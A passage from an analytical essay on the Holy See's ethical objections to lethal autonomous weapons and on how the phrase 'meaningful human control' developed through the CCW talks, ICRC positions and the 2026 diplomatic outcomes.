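In support of the second premise, the mission argued that a machine cannot have empathy, because empathy means being moved oneself by another's misery. It granted that engineers might build a machine that detects distress in a face and responds to it, but denied that this would be empathy. In 2016 it added that a machine has no real body with which to feel. It also argued that nobody can program prudence into a machine, because a machine always follows rules, even when it rewrites its own program, and so cannot be programmed to break them at the right moment.

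The point about prudence is weaker than the point about compassion, which does not depend on how flexible the software is. Systems trained on examples already handle situations for which nobody wrote a rule. Lambert replied that someone must still choose the examples and the teacher, and that learned principles may conflict, but both are also true of soldiers.

In 2014 Tomasi dismissed the "ethical governor", the roboticist Ronald Arkin's term for software that would block unlawful attacks. He said such a program, "even if possible", would not be sufficient. Better engineering therefore cannot answer his argument, though it could answer a complaint that machines confuse civilians with soldiers. The argument also requires the judgement that the chance of mercy is worth keeping even where a machine would obey the law more reliably. It does not require soldiers to be merciful very often, and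 Tomasi admitted that people apply such qualities imperfectly in war.

Lambert was troubled by the effect of these weapons on the attacker's own action, which loses its human content when no person is responsible for it. Unlike many opponents of the weapons, he did not think it more degrading to be killed by a robot than by a person, since a low-flying pilot who drops napalm respects human dignity just as little.

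### Lost responsibility

The Holy See made a separate argument about responsibility, which it changed between 2014 and 2015. Tomasi first warned of an "accountability vacuum" in which no one could be held sufficiently accountable for violations. A year later he said the authority that deployed the weapon would clearly remain responsible, but could always blame a bug, a technical failure or scrambled communications. The mission quoted the legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. The danger in this version is impunity, which might encourage governments to use the weapons for killings they would otherwise avoid.

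Tomasi also raised the question of intention. Under the principle of double effect, an act with both good and bad consequences can be permissible only if the person intends the good ones. A commander who bombs a bridge, foreseeing civilian deaths, can say what he intended, but a machine that chooses the target has no intention for a court or a moralist to examine.

A law that made commanders answer for whatever their autonomous weapons did, even when the weapons malfunctioned, would remove much of the concern about impunity, but it would not address the argument from compassion. Mauri illustrates this with a machine that kills an enemy combatant in full compliance with the law. There would be nothing for anyone to answer for, but the Holy See would still object.

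### Machines that behave better than soldiers

Arkin defends such machines by arguing that soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, anger and revenge, which a robot does not feel. Lambert summarises him as claiming that a properly programmed machine would not retaliate against civilians. Mauri counts the international lawyer Marco Sassòli among the authors who expect autonomous weapons to make war more humane.

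The mission answered in 2015 that an officer with serious training in the law and human values can reduce the barbarity of a war. Lambert conceded that Arkin may be right in some cases, but warned that a machine can malfunction or give military advantage too much weight. He thought the proposal showed a loss of confidence in human beings, and that armies should respond to atrocities with moral education.

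This reply only partly answers the objection. Armies already train their soldiers, and some still murder civilians. If machines did so less often, keeping humans in the decision would lead to more deaths, and the Holy See would have to say that the chance of mercy justified them. Its better reply is that a comparison of violations leaves out the enemies whom soldiers could lawfully have killed but chose to spare.

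### The lawful target and the Martens Clause

Mauri raises a legal difficulty with the case of the spared enemy, though he otherwise supports the position. No rule requires a soldier, let alone a machine, to spare a legitimate target. Compassion is therefore at most morally relevant, and a government could accept everything Tomasi said about it and still deny that the law prohibits autonomous weapons.

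Mauri looks for an answer in the Martens Clause, named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. The clause provides that in cases treaties do not cover, civilians and combatants remain protected by principles of international law derived from custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". At the conference, the larger military powers wanted to be able to execute civilians who took up arms against an occupier, while smaller states wanted to treat them as combatants. The clause's vague wording let both sides agree. The preamble of the CCW repeats the clause.

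Lawyers disagree about what the clause can do. On the cautious view, it helps judges interpret existing law and prevents governments from arguing that anything no treaty forbids is lawful. No weapon has been considered unlawful on the basis of the clause alone, and many states denied that it was binding when the International Court of Justice considered nuclear weapons in the 1990s. Other lawyers treat humanity and public conscience as sources of law in their own right. Mauri favours a version of this view in which these principles bind states directly only where treaties and custom don't cover a case. If that view is right, the moral objection to a machine that kills in compliance with treaties and custom could become a legal one.

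Mauri's answer works only if treaties leave a gap to fill. They cover the killing of enemy combatants, and they permit it, so the gap would have to concern the method, a machine choosing whom to kill. The answer also requires some evidence of what the public conscience dictates, and Mauri notes that even Human Rights Watch has acknowledged that experts and laypeople do not agree about autonomous killing.

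The Holy See itself was late to invoke the clause. Mauri finds the first allusion to it in a statement of April 2018 and the first explicit mention that August, when the delegation called it a "crucial regulating compass". Catholic News Service reported that in March 2019 Jurkovič asked how autonomous weapons could respond to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

### The wording since 2021

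The Holy See eventually used Article 36's phrase. In 2021 it called for "meaningful human control over weapon systems", according to Catholic News Agency, but left out Article 36's reference to individual attacks. Zengarini (2021) reported in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* that the Holy See urged governments that December to work harder for a legally binding instrument and was disappointed at how little progress the Group of Governmental Experts had made.

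At the G7 summit in June 2024, Pope Francis asked governments to think again about developing autonomous weapons that kill, and called for a ban on using them. He said that year that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on artificial intelligence, repeated his call for a ban.

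Pope Leo XIV returned to the matter in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which the Vatican released on 25 May 2026. According to Angelus News, he wrote that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible", which had also worried Tomasi in 2014. Leo wrote that the decision to use lethal force must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". The Holy See had used the word "effective" in 2015, but Leo applied it to the decision to kill, which is where Tomasi had placed the human role in 2014.

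## How governments, the Red Cross and campaigners took up the phrase

### The first Meeting of Experts

The phrase "meaningful human control" was thirteen months old when the first Meeting of Experts opened on 13 May 2014. Wareham recorded that Norway, in its first public statement on the subject, used the phrase at the meeting to define lethal autonomous weapons as systems that would find and attack targets "without any meaningful human control". This definition largely settles the policy, because a government that insists on meaningful control has already rejected weapons that by definition lack it.

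The United Kingdom said it was committed to meaningful human control over all weapons. This was an easy commitment to make, since British ministers had been promising human control for over a year without saying how much. Germany asked what the phrase meant, and India was hesitant about it.

The United States kept to the wording of its 2012 directive, "appropriate" levels of human judgment, which it applied to the full range of activities in developing and using a weapon. The American delegation also objected to describing machines as making decisions. It said that people set the criteria and the machine matches what it senses against them. On this view, engineers and commanders could have exercised all the necessary judgment before anyone launched the weapon, whereas Article 36 wanted a human judgment about each attack.

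Wareham called meaningful human control over targeting and attack decisions "the primary point of common ground" at the meeting, and named ten states that stressed it: Austria, Croatia, France, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. As a campaign coordinator, Wareham had reason to look for agreement. In the same report, Wareham named only five states that concentrated on human control in the opening exchange, in which about thirty spoke. The French chair's report was more guarded, noting that many delegations thought the phrase could be useful for addressing autonomy, while others wanted further study.

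### The campaign's message

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots made meaningful human control a central message at the suggestion of Article 36, one of its founding members. The phrase gave campaigners something to ask of governments that would not endorse a ban. The British government, for example, opposed a new treaty but could support human control.

Governments might have accepted the phrase and done nothing more, so campaigners tied it to the ban. According to Wareham, at the third meeting, in April 2016, they presented a ban as the way to keep people in meaningful control of target selection and of "every individual attack". They had kept the reference to individual attacks that others had dropped.

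In a memorandum to delegates that month, Human Rights Watch argued that human control brings moral judgement to the decision to kill, helps armies obey the law and leaves someone to hold responsible. It also cited as precedents the earlier treaties that banned anti-personnel mines, which the victim sets off, and biological weapons, whose spread the attacker cannot control.

The precedents fit the Holy See's "effective control" of 2015 better than they fit control over individual attacks. A mine keeps killing long after the soldiers who laid it have left. If it reliably switched itself off after a day, its users would have more control over its effects, but still nobody would decide whether to kill the person who stepped on it.

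### The Red Cross and weapons already in service

In March 2014, two months before the first CCW meeting, the ICRC held its own expert meeting with 21 countries. The ICRC started from existing weapons, examining their critical functions (selecting and attacking targets) and asking what control people had over them. For a ship's anti-missile gun, that means finding out which steps the gun performs by itself, what it is set to fire at, how long it stays on, and whether a sailor watches it and can stop it.

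With this method, delegates do not have to predict future technology or agree on what counts as artificial intelligence. They can also use evidence from armed forces that have used such weapons for decades. But the method does not establish the minimum acceptable level of control. A government satisfied with all its existing weapons could conclude that the level of control in each of them is acceptable.

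Many governments also considered existing weapons irrelevant. France said in 2014 that existing automated or remotely controlled systems were not among the technologies of concern. In 2016, sixteen of the states that Wareham lists, including Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, said that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist. The Red Cross used a broader definition, under which some autonomous weapons had been in service for years.

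By 2016 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Article 36 were working on much the same question. Roff and Moyes, who wrote Article 36's paper on control throughout a weapon's life, spoke at the ICRC's second expert meeting that March. The ICRC then submitted its first working paper to the CCW talks. The paper distinguished control during a weapon's development, at its activation and during its operation.

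### From "meaningful control" to "appropriate involvement"

Fifteen states gave their views for the first time in 2015, and as more states took part, they interpreted the phrase in more ways. At that year's Meeting of Experts, Poland suggested that it could also mean "meaningful state control", which moves the requirement from the person directing an attack to the government behind it. The German chair, Michael Biontino, recorded in his report both support for the phrase and complaints that it was too vague.

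In February 2016 two UN special rapporteurs, one of them Heyns, recommended a ban on autonomous weapons "that require no meaningful human control". In 2013 Heyns had asked only for moratoria. At the third Meeting of Experts, the Netherlands said that it did not support deploying weapons that lacked meaningful human control, but could not support a moratorium either.

Pakistan, which wanted a ban, granted that the term had "gained some traction" but said it did not meet the technological, legal and moral requirements. Switzerland preferred to start from the tasks that the law of war regulates and ask what happens when a machine takes over from a person. The United States was willing to discuss the term but repeated its preference for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

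Biontino's compromise was "appropriate human involvement", which he called a "rapprochement" between the two camps and Wareham called awkward. The phrase kept "appropriate" from the American wording but replaced both "control" and "judgment" with "involvement", which is weaker because even a soldier who launches a weapon and walks away has been involved in the attack. The delegates recommended only that the future Group of Governmental Experts consider "views on" such involvement, so they committed no government to it.

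The group's eleven guiding principles of 2018 and 2019 did not restore the phrase. Under them, humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, and "human-machine interaction" should ensure compliance with the law.

### The evidence for the Holy See's influence

Tomasi spoke ninth in the opening exchange of May 2014, after Brazil, Austria and Germany, three of the five states that Wareham singles out for concentrating on human control. Michael Møller, the acting head of the UN's Geneva office, had also spoken earlier and urged delegates to keep "the ultimate decision to end life" under human control. Tomasi's speech cannot have prompted these earlier ones, but the order does not show that he borrowed from them, because delegations usually write their opening statements in advance. Article 36 had been circulating its phrase among delegates since November 2013.

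Wareham's 2014 report lists the Holy See, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt and Pakistan as five states that called for a ban. Tomasi's published text does not use the word "ban". Wareham may have inferred this from Tomasi's insistence that human intervention "must always be present" and his appeal to the blinding laser protocol, or Tomasi may have said more in the room. The report does not name the Holy See among the states that stressed human control, although Tomasi had asked for "meaningful human intervention". This suggests that at least one close observer took his speech mainly as support for a ban.

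Dominique Lambert, the Namur professor who later wrote the main report in the Holy See's collection, is a more plausible channel for its influence. He and Peter Asaro, a co-founder of ICRAC, were the only two specialists who gave presentations in the ethics session, one of the main sessions of the May 2014 meeting, so delegates heard from a thinker close to the Holy See's position. But when Lambert used "meaningful human control" in 2017, he took the phrase from the CCW discussions.

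The Holy See may also have borrowed part of its definition of autonomy from France. In May 2014 France said autonomy implied a lack of human supervision, unpredictable actions and the capacity to adapt to a changing environment. The Holy See's 2015 paper defined autonomous weapons as those that adopt behaviour nobody foresaw or prescribed, which is closer to the French description than to Tomasi's 2014 speech.

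The Holy See had a chance to influence the 2016 meeting, as one of only five states to submit a paper beforehand. Biontino opened the meeting by describing a shared perception that nobody should delegate lethal force to machines "without possibility of human intervention". Tomasi had used the word "intervention" in 2014, but it was common in these debates, and Biontino asked only that intervention be possible.

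The Caritas in Veritate Foundation, the Catholic body in Geneva that published the collection, says that the Holy See's mission worked with partner states, the Red Cross and the campaign from the beginning. This is plausible, given the mission's earlier work on cluster munitions, but the foundation is close to the Holy See, and working together does not show who supplied the ideas. Testimony from a diplomat who changed position after talking to Tomasi would be much better evidence. The nearest thing to testimony from the campaign is Wareham's two reports, whose overviews of the 2014 and 2016 meetings mention the Holy See only as a supporter of a ban.

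### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

From 2024 the Group of Governmental Experts worked on a draft that its Dutch chair revised after each round. The key sentence of the December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), begins "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed", and the purpose is to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. The wording combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term, and omits "meaningful". Delegates were still debating what the wording meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

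The draft is more specific about how states should ensure this control, and several of its measures resemble earlier proposals.

| Measure in the draft of December 2025 | Similar earlier proposal |
|---|---|
| Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Article 36's limits of area and time, 2013 |
| No significant change to the mission by the system itself, including through learning | The Holy See's ban on weapons that "innovate", 2015 |
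| Timely deactivation, or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | ICRAC's means of suspending an attack, 2014; the Holy See's off switch, 2016 |
| A defined perimeter | The Holy See's fully bounded environment, 2016 |

The resemblance to the Holy See's texts of 2015 and 2016 is close but does not prove influence. ICRAC had asked for a way to stop the weapon before the Holy See did, Article 36 had written about bounded areas, and the ICRC had been recommending similar limits for years.

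The draft is further from Tomasi's 2014 rule. An army might, for example, send a munition to hunt tanks inside a marked area for one hour, with a maximum of three strikes, fixed software and a working off switch. If a responsible officer has assessed the legal obligations and likely effects beforehand, the munition could satisfy all the draft's measures even though nobody has decided to attack any particular tank. The draft limits the number of engagements a weapon may undertake autonomously, but it allows more than one.

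It also reverses Norway's 2014 approach, which defined lethal autonomous weapons in a way that excluded any weapon under meaningful human control. The group characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without intervention by a human operator, even if a human set the target parameters. It treats human judgement and control as conditions for using such a weapon lawfully. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that an earlier version of the draft prohibited systems operating without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The December text does not include that prohibition.

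### The Red Cross's position and the report of September 2026

Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricting the rest. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the draft's requirement of human judgement and control and considered the text a sufficient basis for a treaty. But it objected that the draft did not prohibit weapons designed or used to target people, and no longer restricted attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Without that limit, a weapon could be sent to attack a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning, though the bus may be carrying only civilians by the time the weapon reaches it.

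The Red Cross's proposed ban is narrower than Tomasi's rule. It covers a weapon that responds to the presence of a person or uses a profile of a person to find its target. The ban would not cover a weapon that recognises a tank and kills its crew, but Tomasi's rule would, because it requires a human to intervene in every decision over life and death.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) called this a diplomatic breakthrough, but warned that the agreed description of the weapons leaves key questions open. For example, its reference to weapons and components "operating together" might cover sensors that are not themselves weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the report as understating the group's progress but sufficient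 to start negotiations.

Some governments thought they were conceding little. In its statement on the last day, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey said it understood the references to control and human judgment as neither creating a new legal standard nor requiring constant direct control over a weapon in every phase of its use. Few advocates of meaningful human control had asked for constant control, and the larger disagreement is over whether the words add anything to existing law.

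### The General Assembly and the Review Conference

Supporters of new rules have also gone to the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a resolution. In December 2023, 152 states voted for a resolution that asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, including on "the role of humans in the use of force". A year later, 166 voted for another, which set up consultations in New York. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries supported a further resolution, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The votes show broad support for international rules, but the resolutions are not binding and do not define human control.

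Support for negotiations had also grown within the CCW. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Before the Review Conference of November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed talks to produce a draft protocol in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees suggested 2028.

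The conference ran past its last scheduled day into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority weakened its proposal, first giving up the commitment to a protocol and then accepting an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by half past three the conference had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that advocates new international law, and blames the United States as well as Russia.

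ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms that the parties will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half empty. The campaign called the mandate "watered-down". Twelve days after the conference, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law and policy blog, urged governments to return to a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.
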